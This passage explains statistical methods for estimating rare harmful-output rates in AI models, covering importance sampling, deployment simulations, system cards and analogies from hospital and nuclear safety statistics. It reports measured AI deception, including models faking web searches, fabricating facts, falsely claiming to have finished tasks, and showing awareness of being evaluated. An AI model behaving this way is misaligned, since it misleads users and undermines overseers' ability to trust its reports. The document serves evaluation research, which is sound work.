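### When the less safe variant misses a form of harm

When the estimate is zero, the evaluator at least knows that the test found nothing. Importance sampling can also fail when it finds many harmful outputs. Suppose the model in the running example, which has a harm rate of 0.1%, produces harm of form A in 0.01% of its outputs and form B in 0.09%, and a less safe variant produces form A in half of its outputs but form B in only 0.01%.

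In 97% of tests with 300 samples, the evaluator sees about 150 examples of form A and none of form B. The estimate in these tests is about 0.01%, which is ten times too low, and its calculated standard error is only 6% of the estimate. Nearly all the other tests contain one example of form B, with a weight of 9, and give an estimate of about 3%, which is thirty times too high. The estimate is unbiased, but an evaluator who runs only one test has no reason to doubt the result.

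Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, found this problem in real models. They trained versions of the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to write more secure code and estimated how often these still failed a security check. Their method, ALE, labels 1,024 outputs from a less safe variant. From these, it estimates the variant's failure rate and how quickly that rate falls in the direction of the target model, then extends the trend to the target. The result is biased if the trend bends. The same outputs also give an importance-sampling estimate.

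ALE builds on logit-path extrapolation, another method from 2026, which measures the failure rate at several points between the model and a less safe variant, fits a straight line to the logarithms of the rates, and extends the line to the model. No theory guarantees that the logarithms follow a straight line, and they curve away from one where failures become very common. With 1,024 labels in total for each method, the median error on 32 targets was a factor of 2.11 for logit-path extrapolation and 1.35 for ALE.

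Of ALE's 41 main estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of independent direct counts. The paper's main table lists bias and spread separately. Bias is the geometric mean of the ratios of estimates to direct counts, and spread is the factor by which these ratios scatter around that mean. A perfect method would have a value of 1 for both. The last column below combines them on a logarithmic scale, just as squared bias and variance add up to mean squared error.

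| Task | Estimate | Bias | Spread | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short expressions | ALE extrapolation | 0.91 | 1.78 | 1.8 |
| Short expressions | Importance sampling, same outputs | 0.68 | 1.55 | 1.8 |
| Short expressions | Importance sampling, variant chosen with extra labels | 0.85 | 1.32 | 1.4 |
| Whole functions | ALE extrapolation | 1.21 | 2.36 | 2.4 |
| Whole functions | Importance sampling, same outputs | 0.78 | 6.25 | 6.4 |
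| Whole functions | Importance sampling, variant chosen with extra labels | 0.52 | 4.10 | 4.7 |

On short expressions, importance sampling from a well-chosen variant was the most accurate, though it needed about four times as many labels as ALE. On whole functions, the extrapolation did much better because its spread was much smaller.

An unbiased method can have a "bias" of 0.52 because "unbiased" refers to the ordinary average of its estimates, while "bias" here refers to their geometric mean. If an estimate is usually too low and occasionally far too high, its ordinary average can be exactly right while its geometric mean is well below the truth. Conversely, an estimate with a "bias" of exactly 1 and a spread of 2.36 would be about 45% too high on average if the logarithms of its errors were normally distributed.

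The large spread on whole functions comes from failures that the less safe variant rarely wrote. Reichherzer and colleagues measured coverage, the share of failures in the direct count whose code also appeared among the variant's failures. The table gives each estimate as a multiple of the direct count for five of the twelve targets.

| Coverage | ALE extrapolation | Importance sampling, same outputs | Importance sampling, chosen variant |
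|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0.016 |
| 0% | 0.86 | 11 | 0.39 |
| 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 0.055 |
| 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 1.55 |
| 100% | 1.21 | 0.94 | 1.01 |

Importance sampling was within a few percent of the direct count with full coverage, but with no coverage it could be more than 70 times too low or 11 times too high. The extrapolation was less precise under good conditions, but its worst error was a factor of about eight. In a separate experiment on short expressions, one output supplied 99.1% of an importance-sampling estimate. That output did not appear when the researchers sampled from a slightly less safe variant, and the new estimate was 283 times too low.

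Evaluators can learn the coverage only from a direct count, which they are trying to avoid. ALE reports the importance-sampling estimate as a cross-check on the extrapolation, and a large gap between them, such as the factor of 100 in the top row, is a useful warning. Agreement between estimates is less informative. For the target with 12% coverage, the two importance-sampling estimates are close to each other, but both are about 20 times too low.

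### How accurate the reference counts are

The "true" probabilities in these experiments are also raw rates. In Wu and Hilton's test bed, a token with a probability of 10⁻⁹ should appear about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference value has a relative standard error of 48%. At 10⁻⁷ this falls to about 5%. The noise is small compared with the estimation errors, which often exceed a factor of ten, but it can affect close comparisons. When Parulekar and Liu removed tokens with fewer than 20 appearances, GA-AMLS no longer beat QLD consistently at α = 1.5. GA-AMLS still did better in all three models on tokens that appeared 50 to 200 times, but QLD did better in the two larger models on tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times.

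The reference estimates for whole responses are less precise at the rates that matter. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a 95% interval from 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues print the upper end as 0.018%, which appears to be a typo. One harmful response in 10,000 gives an interval from 0.00025% to 0.056%, so direct counts can barely test the claim about rates near 10⁻⁴.

Angell and colleagues also left out requests for which the direct count found no harmful responses, which were 82% of requests for the model Olmo-3-7B. This distorts the comparison for the rarest harms that remain. A request with a true rate of 0.005% has a 39% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 10,000. If it does, its reference value is at least 0.01%, twice the true rate, so a perfectly accurate estimate would look too low.

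Reichherzer and colleagues required at least five failures in the direct count for their main comparisons. The smallest case, five failures in 50,000, gives an interval from 0.003% to 0.023%. The labels can also be wrong. For that target, the benchmark counted outputs as security failures because they did not handle an error as the test required, even though all of them used a safe way of loading data.

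Wu and Hilton's test bed covers probabilities as low as one in a billion, but only for single tokens from tiny models given random input. The direct counts for whole responses from larger models go no lower than a few in 100,000. To check an estimate of one in a million to within 10%, researchers would need about 100 million responses and a judge that wrongly flagged far fewer than one harmless response in a million.

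## Deployed models: predicted rates against observed rates

After a model is deployed, its developer can count harmful outputs on users' prompts and compare that count with an earlier forecast. OpenAI has published such a comparison, with samples so large that random scatter is a minor problem for most of the behaviours it tracks, and the remaining errors are mostly bias.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

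In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have a new model write the next response. A grader, GPT-5 Thinking, then checks each response for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a web search. The share of responses the grader flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same grader checks real conversations with that model.

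The data come from about 1.3 million conversations with four models between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4 Thinking and 200,000 with each of its three predecessors. The data exclude conversations with attached files and all conversations by business customers, programmers using the API, and users who have not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of each deployment.

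The running example's harm rate of 0.1% would produce about 200 flags in 200,000 conversations, enough to estimate the rate with a standard error of 7% of its value. Most kinds of disallowed content are rarer. For GPT-5.4, the median category was graphic violence, at 13.7 per 100,000 responses. A test of 300 trials would find no graphic violence 96% of the time.

For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. The model had been in use for weeks by then, but nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so they made the published forecasts without having seen the outcomes.

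### How close the forecasts came

According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors can be roughly ten times as large. The worst error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the grader later found 35.2.

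To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own past conversations. The largest errors remained even though the model and prompts matched real use, so most of the error came from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI has since fixed what it suspects was the main difference, a separate software pipeline for generating the responses. Tools are harder to simulate because they depend on websites and files that change. In a trial with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, a second model imitated the tools. When this model could consult the original conversation, the code and past tool results, another model trying to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, up from 11.6% without that access.

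Across 60 pairs of behaviour and release, predicted and observed rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Some of this correlation arises because some behaviours are always far more common than others. The published rates for GPT-5.4 alone give a correlation with observed rates of 0.88 for the simulation's predictions and 0.87 for the rates of the previous model, GPT-5.2.

Predicting how rates change between models is a harder test. In 84% of cases where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. A behaviour that occurs at exactly that rate would be absent from 37% of samples of 200,000 messages.

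### The previous model's rate as a forecast

The forecast that takes the least work is that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. It uses the old model's rate as the prior mean and gives no weight to new trials. Its sampling noise is small for common behaviours. A rate of 50 in 100,000, measured on 200,000 conversations, rests on about 100 flags and has a standard error of about 10% of the rate. At 1 in 100,000, there would be only about two flags, and the standard error would be about 71%. The rest of the forecast's error is bias, equal to the change in the rate from the old model to the new one.

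The simulation's error is also mostly bias, but this bias comes from imperfect replay. The simulation should therefore forecast better than the old rate only where the true rate changes by more than the simulation's typical error, a factor of about 1.5. The GPT-5.4 results roughly fit this expectation: the simulation was closer to the observed rate than the old rate was in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by at least that factor, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less.

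Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate overall, but the data do not support it (p = 0.66). An earlier version of the analysis gave the simulation a small average advantage because someone had copied the old rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. After the correction, the simulation had a small average disadvantage.

The 8 out of 11 should be interpreted with care, because it covers only the categories whose rates changed. Those are the categories where the old rate was a poor forecast, and nobody can identify them before release. An evaluator could have known in advance where the simulation's forecast differed from the old rate. They differed by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the simulation was closer to the truth in only four of those. For harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking,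 it predicted a large fall and the rate rose. A large predicted change for GPT-5.4 was therefore a good reason to investigate, but not to discard the old rate.

The choice of score matters here too. The registered test used the binomial likelihood, which is proper. For a rare behaviour with true rate p and forecast x, the loss in excess of a perfect forecast is approximately

p × [x/p − ln(x/p) − 1]

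Common behaviours dominate the average because of the p in front. The forecast was 2.5 times too low for fabricated facts and 3.5 times too low for extremism, but fabricated facts added about 40 times as much to the loss. The part in brackets is Itakura-Saito loss with the forecast and the truth exchanged, so the score penalizes an overestimate more than an underestimate by the same factor. A team worried mainly about rare and severe harms would probably not choose this score.

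### Two hypothetical combinations

Williams and colleagues report no weighted combination of the simulated rate and the old rate, although shrinkage theory gives a reason to try one. We can calculate an equal average from their published rates, but only as an illustration, because nobody made this forecast before the release. For false claims about tools, for example, the old rate was 65.0 per 100,000 and the simulated rate was 198.2. Their average is 131.6, and the observed rate was 206.8.

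| Forecast for GPT-5.4, 20 categories | Average excess loss (× 10⁻⁵) | Median error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 11.7 | 1.5 times | 21 times |
| Previous model's rate | 8.5 | 1.5 times | 5.1 times |
| Equal average of the two (hypothetical) | 6.2 | 1.6 times | 5.5 times |

The average of the two forecasts has the lowest loss, by more than a quarter, but its median error is no better. It does well because it limits the error when one forecast is badly wrong. It still has the lowest loss if we leave out the three most influential categories.

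Averaging the two forecasts cannot remove an error they share. Both were wrong in the same direction in 16 of the 20 categories, and too low in 11 of those. The weighted average lies between the two forecasts, so it was also too low in those 11 categories.

A second combination is meant to correct the simulation's bias rather than dilute it. It multiplies the old model's observed rate by the ratio of the new model's simulated rate to the old model's. If the simulation understates harassment by the same factor for every model, that factor cancels in the ratio. For hate, the simulated rate rose from 14.3 to 25.1 per 100,000 and the old model's observed rate was 17.8, so the forecast is 17.8 × 25.1/14.3, or 31.2. The new model's observed rate was 39.0, which is closer to this forecast than to the simulated rate of 25.1.

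The paper gives the necessary rates for nine kinds of disallowed content. In the table's units, the average excess loss for these nine is 1.2 with the ratio, compared with 1.8 for the equal average, 1.9 for the simulation and 2.2 for the old rate. This calculation was also made in hindsight, for one release, and the ratio would be very noisy for a behaviour with only two or three flags. Still, the result suggests that the old model's data are more useful for checking the simulation than as an alternative estimate.

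Either combination works only if the old rate still holds. Williams and colleagues found that rates often varied more from week to week within one model's deployment than from one model to the next, although system prompt updates may explain some of this. They based their forecasts on a long period of past conversations, and now think the most recent ones would have been a better choice.

### Public conversations in place of private ones

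Outside evaluators cannot see OpenAI's traffic. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their chats published. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write the final response in about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the flagged rates for 19 categories with estimates from real traffic.

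The forecasts were rough but informative. They correlated with the observed rates at 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the observed rate. Sheahan and Carroll also ranked the five models within each category, which removes the stable differences between behaviours, and the average rank correlation was still 0.57. GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking in the conversations at a rate similar to the one in its real deployment, although the models in the original chats had never shown it.

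In a direct comparison over three models, Williams and colleagues found that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 when based on WildChat and 1.75 when based on recent private traffic. Predictions based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, which is better than chance but not reliable enough for an evaluator to rely on heavily for a single category.

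A larger sample would not fix this, because people now use the models differently. About two thirds of the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Six categories concern behaviour that matters most when a model works as an agent, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. For these, Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the others. That gap is hard to reconcile with average errors below a factor of three, and ratios of very small counts may account for much of it. Still, one would expect short, old chats to produce larger errors in these categories.

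An outside evaluator also cannot read a model's private reasoning, which the grader uses to judge deception. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning, the average error for these categories rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, though the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

### The same grader on both sides

In each study, the same grader labels the simulated and real responses. This makes the comparison fair, but the grader's mistakes can affect both the predicted and observed rates and go unnoticed.

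Suppose a grader catches every harmful response but also wrongly flags 10 in every 100,000 harmless ones. If the true harm rate rises from 1 to 3 in 100,000, the flagged rate rises from about 11 to 13. A forecast of 12 would look accurate, with an error of 8%, even though the true harm rate had tripled. Using the old flagged rate of 11 as the forecast would look nearly as accurate. Eight of the 20 observed rates for GPT-5.4 were in about this range or lower.

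OpenAI had validated the graders for earlier reports, and Williams and colleagues describe their results as how often a fixed procedure, which may be imperfect, raises a flag. The forecasts are therefore good evidence of how often the grader will flag, but estimating the rate of actual harm from them requires human labels and the correction for judge error.

Sheahan and Carroll used an OpenAI model to judge responses from 15 models by four developers, and acknowledge that it may favour its own family, which could skew comparisons between companies. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias.

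### Deliberately difficult prompts

OpenAI also tests its models on prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The table compares GPT-5.4's harm rates on these prompts with its simulated and observed rates.

| Category | Difficult prompts | Simulation | Observed after release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 0.037% | 0.063% |
| Violence | 16.9% | 0.012% | 0.014% |
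| Sexual content | 6.7% | 0.092% | 0.110% |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 0.012% | 0.011% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0013% | 0.0046% |

The rate on difficult prompts is about 330 times the observed rate for harassment, 1,200 times for violence and 60 times for sexual content. In the last two rows of the table, it is lower than the observed rate. Choosing between raw and shrunken estimates does not have effects this large. Even with a mean of zero, a prior would need the weight of about 330 times as many trials as the test itself to shrink the harassment estimate from 21% to 0.063%, and the same prior would reduce the estimate for sexual content to a fifth of the observed rate.

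The difficult prompts are meant for stress-testing, and OpenAI warns that the rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic. Those rates could still be useful for forecasting if they rose and fell with the observed rates. Williams and colleagues checked this for disallowed content in three successive releases. Of 13 changes by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction of 12 and the difficult prompts only 7. Three of the difficult prompts' six misses were for extremism, where they drew no harmful outputs from any of the models, so their rate stayed at zero. Without these three changes the gap is much smaller, with 9 of 10 predicted correctly by the simulation and 7 by the difficult prompts.

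Williams and colleagues also tried to convert the scores on difficult prompts into real-world rates. For each category, they fitted a line on logarithmic scales to the three previous models and used it to predict GPT-5.4's rate. A line has two parameters, so three points provide little check on the fit. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had a harm rate of zero on the difficult prompts, and the line predicted 0.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the observed rate was 11.4. The simulation's forecast was better than the line's in six of nine categories. The difference in average score has a p-value of 0.047, but Williams and colleagues corrected a mistake in the fitted lines after seeing the outcomes, so they do not treat the result as confirmation.

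Difficult prompts are still needed to test for harms too rare to appear in a simulation. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of including a case. Difficult prompts might provoke the failure, but the resulting rate would not indicate how often it happens in ordinary use.

### How system cards report harm rates

Developers publish many of their test results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives raw pass rates without intervals. For harassment, it reports 0.790 on difficult prompts and 99.9534% on representative ones, in separate tables. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) also keeps the two kinds of prompt in separate sections.

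The representative rates come from an early version of the simulation. The card doesn't give their sample size, so readers can't tell how many of the four decimal places are meaningful. For extremism, GPT-5.2's pass rate is "100.0000%". Williams and colleagues later put that model's observed rate of extremist content at about 0.8 in 100,000. The Jeffreys estimate performs badly with 300 trials, but it would be a sensible replacement for the zero failure rate in a sample of 200,000 responses. With no flags in that many responses, it gives 0.25 in 100,000.

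The card's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were too low in 10 of the 11 categories of disallowed content, although OpenAI had expected the real rates to be lower than forecast because other safeguards would stop some harmful outputs. For emotional reliance (responses that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the model), the card implies 9.6 cases per 100,000, and the grader later found 32.1. The comparison is imprecise because some GPT-5.2 figures also differ between the card and the later paper, which suggests that the samples or the measurements had changed. Still, a sampling interval around each forecast would not have covered errors of this kind.

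OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 95% intervals for a fixed set of jailbreak prompts and warns that finding no failures in one test does not show that the model will behave well elsewhere. It also reports raw counts from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, in which GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, received 73.

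Readers can use these counts to calculate their own intervals or apply their own priors. Astra's rate is 0.063%, with a 95% interval from about 0.043% to 0.088%. The card reports the difference between the models as 53% fewer flags. If the flags are independent, the data are compatible with a reduction of about 30% to 70%.

These intervals assume that the simulation represents real use. Astra's reasoning showed awareness that it might be in an evaluation in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still received about 57% fewer flags than Sol. This result supports the comparison between the two models more strongly than it supports 0.063% as a forecast of Astra's rate in real use.

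## Experience in medicine and nuclear safety with shrunken rates

AI developers mostly publish raw rates, but two US government agencies have more experience with shrunken ones. Medicare, the health insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has published shrunken death rates for hospitals, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a handbook on estimating equipment failure rates from sparse data.

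### Death rates at small hospitals

Medicare's Hospital Compare website published a rate of death within 30 days of a heart attack for each hospital. The national rate was about 15%, but many hospitals had too few patients to measure their own rate reliably. According to *National Patterns of Risk-Standardized Mortality and Readmission*, the median hospital had 40 eligible heart attack patients in the three years to June 2012, and a quarter had ten or fewer. A hospital with ten patients and a true death rate of 15% has a one-in-five chance of recording no deaths and a one-in-twenty chance of recording a rate of 40% or more.

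Medicare's model predicts the log-odds of a patient's death by adding a hospital effect to the effects of the patient's risk factors, such as age and earlier heart attacks. It assumes the hospital effects come from one normal distribution, which pulls every hospital's estimate toward the same national average, with the strongest pull on small hospitals. Medicare publishes the ratio of the deaths predicted at the hospital to the deaths predicted for the same patients at an average hospital, multiplied by the national death rate.

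Shrinking can greatly reduce the apparent differences even between larger hospitals. *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* covers 68 Swedish hospitals, each with at least 107 heart attack patients. Their raw death rates ranged from 3.5% to 17.3%, and their shrunken rates from 6.3% to 12.2%.

For some operations, shrunken rates have also forecast later death rates much better than raw rates did. Among US hospitals that removed parts of the pancreas, the 20% with the lowest raw death rates in 2003–2004 had a death rate of 7.6% over the next two years, while the 20% with the lowest shrunken rates had a death rate of 2.7%. The group with the lowest raw rates probably included small hospitals that had been lucky. For heart bypass surgery, which is more common, shrinking improved forecasts only for the hospitals that did the fewest operations.

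### What the national average concealed

Hospitals that treat few heart attacks tend to have higher death rates, even for similar patients. Shrinking their estimated rates toward the national average therefore tends to make the estimates too low. Silber, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2010), in *The Hospital Compare Mortality Model and the Volume–Outcome Relationship*, examined 208,157 heart attack patients at 3,629 hospitals and found that Medicare's model significantly underestimated deaths at small hospitals. The model's predictions improved when they added each hospital's number of heart attack patients.

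Each small hospital has too few patients to reveal this error, so the hospitals have to be studied as a group. George, Ročková and colleagues (2015), in *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, fitted Medicare's model to two years of data and used it to predict deaths in the following six months. The 20% of hospitals with the lowest volume had 1,302 patients in total during those six months, and the researchers matched each one with five similar patients at high-volume hospitals.

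| Death rate within 30 days | Low-volume hospitals | Similar patients at high-volume hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | 28.3% | 19.8% |
| Predicted by Medicare's model | 23.1% | 21.6% |
| Predicted with a target that depends on volume | 28.4% | 20.7% |

Medicare's model predicted about 301 deaths at the low-volume hospitals, but 369 patients died. Its estimates showed a gap of 1.5 percentage points, when the real gap was 8.5. The model in the last row also shrinks each hospital's rate, but toward the average for hospitals of similar volume, and it recovers most of the gap.

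George and colleagues criticize the common belief that shrinkage can do no harm. They trace it partly to Stein's paradox, a result about total error under special conditions. Medicare's model shrank the estimates for hundreds of hospitals toward a target that was wrong in the same direction for all of them, and those hospitals had the least data to correct the error.

George and colleagues also counted the hospitals whose 95% interval lay entirely above the national death rate. None of the 1,116 smallest hospitals were in this group under Medicare's model, but 906 were under their fullest model, which also uses staffing levels and the ability to perform certain heart procedures. This is better evidence about small hospitals as a group than about any one of the 906, because each had so few patients. They concede that a good small hospital may be unable to overcome the poor results of its peers.

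### The statisticians' reply

The agency that runs Medicare had meanwhile asked a committee of statisticians to review the model. Their report, *Statistical Issues in Assessing Hospital Performance* (Ash, Fienberg and colleagues, 2012), defended shrinkage itself. A hospital with two heart attack patients can only have a raw death rate of 0%, 50% or 100%, but its true rate is very likely between 5% and 25%. The committee argued that published rates should vary little if hospitals truly differ little.

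The choice of target was more contentious. The committee separated it from the choice of benchmark, which is the number of deaths expected for a hospital's patients at the national standard. Everyone agreed that the benchmark should not depend on volume, because otherwise a small hospital with results typical of small hospitals would be rated as average, however bad those results were. But volume could still help estimate the hospital's own death rate, which Medicare compares with the benchmark.

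Ash and colleagues gave three reasons for caution even there. A target based on volume could be unfair to small hospitals that perform well. Low volume may result from poor care as well as cause it, since patients may go elsewhere. And small hospitals may look worse than they are if the model does not fully account for how ill their patients were on arrival.

The first objection applies to any target, since the national average makes good large hospitals look worse than they are and bad small ones look better. The second matters less for estimating death rates than for explaining them, because volume can improve a prediction whether or not it affects death rates. George and colleagues also found a strong association when they used a hospital's number of beds, which does not depend on its recent death rate. The third objection is the most serious, because it means the measured rates could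 be biased, which no choice of target would fix.

Ash and colleagues neither endorsed nor rejected volume as part of the target. They saw a strong case for using other features such as the number of beds, thought volume from earlier years was probably acceptable, and made testing such targets a top priority. *Improving The Accuracy Of Hospital Quality Ratings* (2020) still cited the model's underestimates for small hospitals a decade after Silber and colleagues had reported them.

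The committee also described unpublished work by Wolfe and Kalbfleisch on a simple shrinkage model like Medicare's. Compared with separate estimates for each facility, the model's estimates had a lower MSE on average but a higher MSE for exceptional facilities, and they made outliers much harder to detect. Pooling had a similar effect on the estimates for the ten harm categories. Medicare's agency used separate estimates for kidney dialysis centers, and the committee suggested that these centers may all have enough events for separate estimates.

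### A pump that rarely fails

Engineers estimate the risk of a reactor accident by combining the failure probabilities of many components. A particular kind of pump may have failed once or never at one plant, but many times across the industry. An estimate of zero from the plant's own record would be especially misleading because engineers multiply the probabilities along each possible path to an accident, so a zero would make every path that includes that failure look impossible.

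*Handbook of Parameter Estimation for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (Atwood, LaChance and colleagues, 2003), written for the NRC, explains how to combine industry data with a plant's own record. It uses beta priors for failures per demand (each time the equipment has to start) and gamma priors for failures per hour. One option is the constrained noninformative prior, which takes its mean from industry data and otherwise assumes as little as possible.

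For a failure rate λ per hour, the Jeffreys prior is proportional to λ^(−1/2). Fixing the mean while adding as little other information as possible multiplies this by e^(−bλ), where the chosen mean determines b. The result is a gamma distribution that adds half an imaginary failure to the data. For rare failures per demand, the corresponding beta prior also adds about half a failure. The informed prior in the running example, with half a harmful output in 200 trials, has this form.

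Suppose pumps of one type fail to start on 0.5% of demands across the industry. The prior then counts as half a failure in 100 demands, so its strength is 100. If a plant's pumps have failed once in 50 demands, the estimate is (1 + 0.5)/(50 + 100), or 1.0%, which is between the industry's rate of 0.5% and the plant's raw rate of 2%.

| Failures in 50 demands | Raw rate | Jeffreys prior | Constrained prior | Industry record counted in full |
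|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% | 0.33% | 0.50% |
| 1 | 2% | 2.9% | 1.0% | 0.50% |
| 5 | 10% | 10.8% | 3.7% | 0.52% |

The Jeffreys prior gives a plant with no failures an estimate of twice the industry average. The last column treats an industry record of 100 failures in 20,000 demands as if it were the plant's own, so the plant's actual results hardly change the estimate. This confuses how precisely we know the industry average with how similar the plants are. Twenty thousand demands can determine the average very precisely even if some plants fail ten times as often as others.

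The constrained prior is deliberately vague about those differences. An analyst with records from many plants can instead fit the prior's strength by partial pooling, as is done for harm categories. If the plants are very similar, the fitted prior will be equivalent to more than 100 demands.

The five failures in the bottom row show why an analyst should compare the data with the prior before combining them. Under the constrained prior, the probability of five or more failures in 50 demands is about 0.1%. The plant may have a faulty batch of pumps or poor maintenance, in which case the industry average is a poor basis for estimating its failure rate, and the weighted average of 3.7% is probably too low. Investigating the failures makes more sense than reporting that average.

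Squaring a good estimate of one pump's failure rate can understate the chance that a plant's two pumps both fail when needed. After no failures in 50 demands, the estimated rate is 0.33%, and squaring it gives a chance of about 1 in 90,000. But both pumps share the same unknown rate, so if it is high for one, it is high for the other. Averaging the squared rate over the posterior accounts for this and gives about 1 in 30,000, three times as high. The difference remains even if one pump's failure never causes the other's.

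### Counting and ranking the worst cases

Hospital regulators often want to know how many hospitals have unacceptable death rates and which ones are worst. Shrunken estimates are poorly suited to counting those hospitals, even when the prior is exactly right, because they vary less than the true rates. Statisticians call this under-dispersion. It occurs because the shrunken estimates are posterior means, and the variance of the true rates equals the variance of the posterior means plus the average posterior variance.

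In a beta-binomial model with equal sample sizes, the variance of the shrunken estimates is n/(n + m) times that of the true rates. For the thousand harm categories considered earlier, with 300 trials each (n) and a prior strength of 200 (m), the ratio is 60%. The raw rates vary too much, with 167% of the true variance, because they include sampling noise. The table shows how this affects a count of categories with harm rates above 1.2%.

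| Set of rates | Standard deviation | Categories above 1.2% | MSE (× 10⁻⁶) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 0.35 points | 28 | 0 |
| Raw rates | 0.45 points | 50 | 8.3 |
| Shrunken estimates | 0.27 points | 15 | 5.0 |
| Constrained Bayes estimates | 0.35 points | 27 | 5.6 |

The shrunken estimates have the lowest MSE, but a count based on them misses nearly half of the dangerous categories. The constrained Bayes estimates in the last row, which Thomas Louis and Malay Ghosh developed, spread the shrunken estimates out until their variance matches that of the true rates. This multiplies each estimate's distance from the group mean by 1.29 here, which raises the estimate for a category with five harmful outputs from 1.1% to 1.35%. The MSE rises by 13% but is still about a third lower than that of the raw rates.

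Shen and Louis (1998), in *Triple‐goal estimates in two‐stage hierarchical models*, looked for estimates that would perform well as individual values, as a ranking and as an estimate of the distribution, though no set of estimates can be best at all three. Their method first combines the posterior distributions of all units into one estimate of how the true rates are distributed. It then ranks the units by their expected rank and gives the highest-ranked unit the top value from that distribution, the next unit the next value, and so on.

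This would work less well for rare harms. Of the thousand categories, 632 have no harmful outputs in 300 trials, so the method would have to rank them arbitrarily and assign different rates to categories with identical results.

An evaluator who only needs to know how many categories are above the limit can find out more simply by calculating the posterior probability that each category's rate is above it, then adding up the probabilities. A category with five harmful outputs has a shrunken estimate below the 1.2% limit but about a 36% chance of a true rate above it, so it adds 0.36 to the count. The total over all thousand categories is 28 on average, which is the correct number. Ash and colleagues suggested that Medicare publish such probabilities for hospitals.

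Ranking categories by these probabilities can also give different outliers than ranking them by the estimates. With the same prior, a category with 6 harmful outputs in 300 trials has an estimate of 1.3%, and one with 2 in 30 has an estimate of 1.1%. But the smaller sample leaves more uncertainty, so the second category has about a 1.6% chance of a true rate above 3%, compared with 0.4% for the first. A team worried about rates above 3% would therefore start with the second category, even though the first has the higher estimate.

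*Loss Function Based Ranking in Two-Stage, Hierarchical Models* (Lin, Louis and colleagues, 2003) compared ranking methods designed for different goals. Ranks that minimize the squared error in rank performed very well across a broad range of goals, including some they were not designed for. The choice of method matters even less when every unit has the same number of trials, because the methods give essentially the same order.

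### How far the comparison with AI models holds

The experience with small hospitals applies most directly to harm categories with unequal numbers of trials. Evaluators may run fewer trials in biology or cybersecurity because the outputs need expert judges. If models also tend to behave worse there, the sample size is related to the harm rate, as it is for hospitals, and shrinking the rates for those categories toward the overall average will make them look too safe. An evaluator can check for this by comparing the total predicted and observed harmful outputs across all the categories with few trials.

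That check needs far more data when harms are rare. George and colleagues' data included 369 deaths among 1,302 patients. At a harm rate of 0.1%, an evaluator would need about 369,000 outputs to find 369 harmful ones.

The comparison is weaker when the prior comes from earlier models. Medicare can use data from more than 4,500 hospitals to estimate how much hospitals differ, but a developer may have only four comparable earlier models. Even if the developer knew their true rates exactly and the rates were normally distributed, the 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from 0.57 to 3.7 times the estimate. The best prior strength depends on the square of the standard deviation, so it would be uncertain by a factor of more than 40. Hundreds of thousands of conversations with each earlier model would not narrow this range, just as 20,000 demands on the industry's pumps do not show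 how similar the plants are.

Pumps of one design can also stay in service for decades, while developers replace their models within months. More than half of the misbehaviour rates that OpenAI tracked changed substantially between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so a prior based on the older model would often have been tightly concentrated around an outdated rate.
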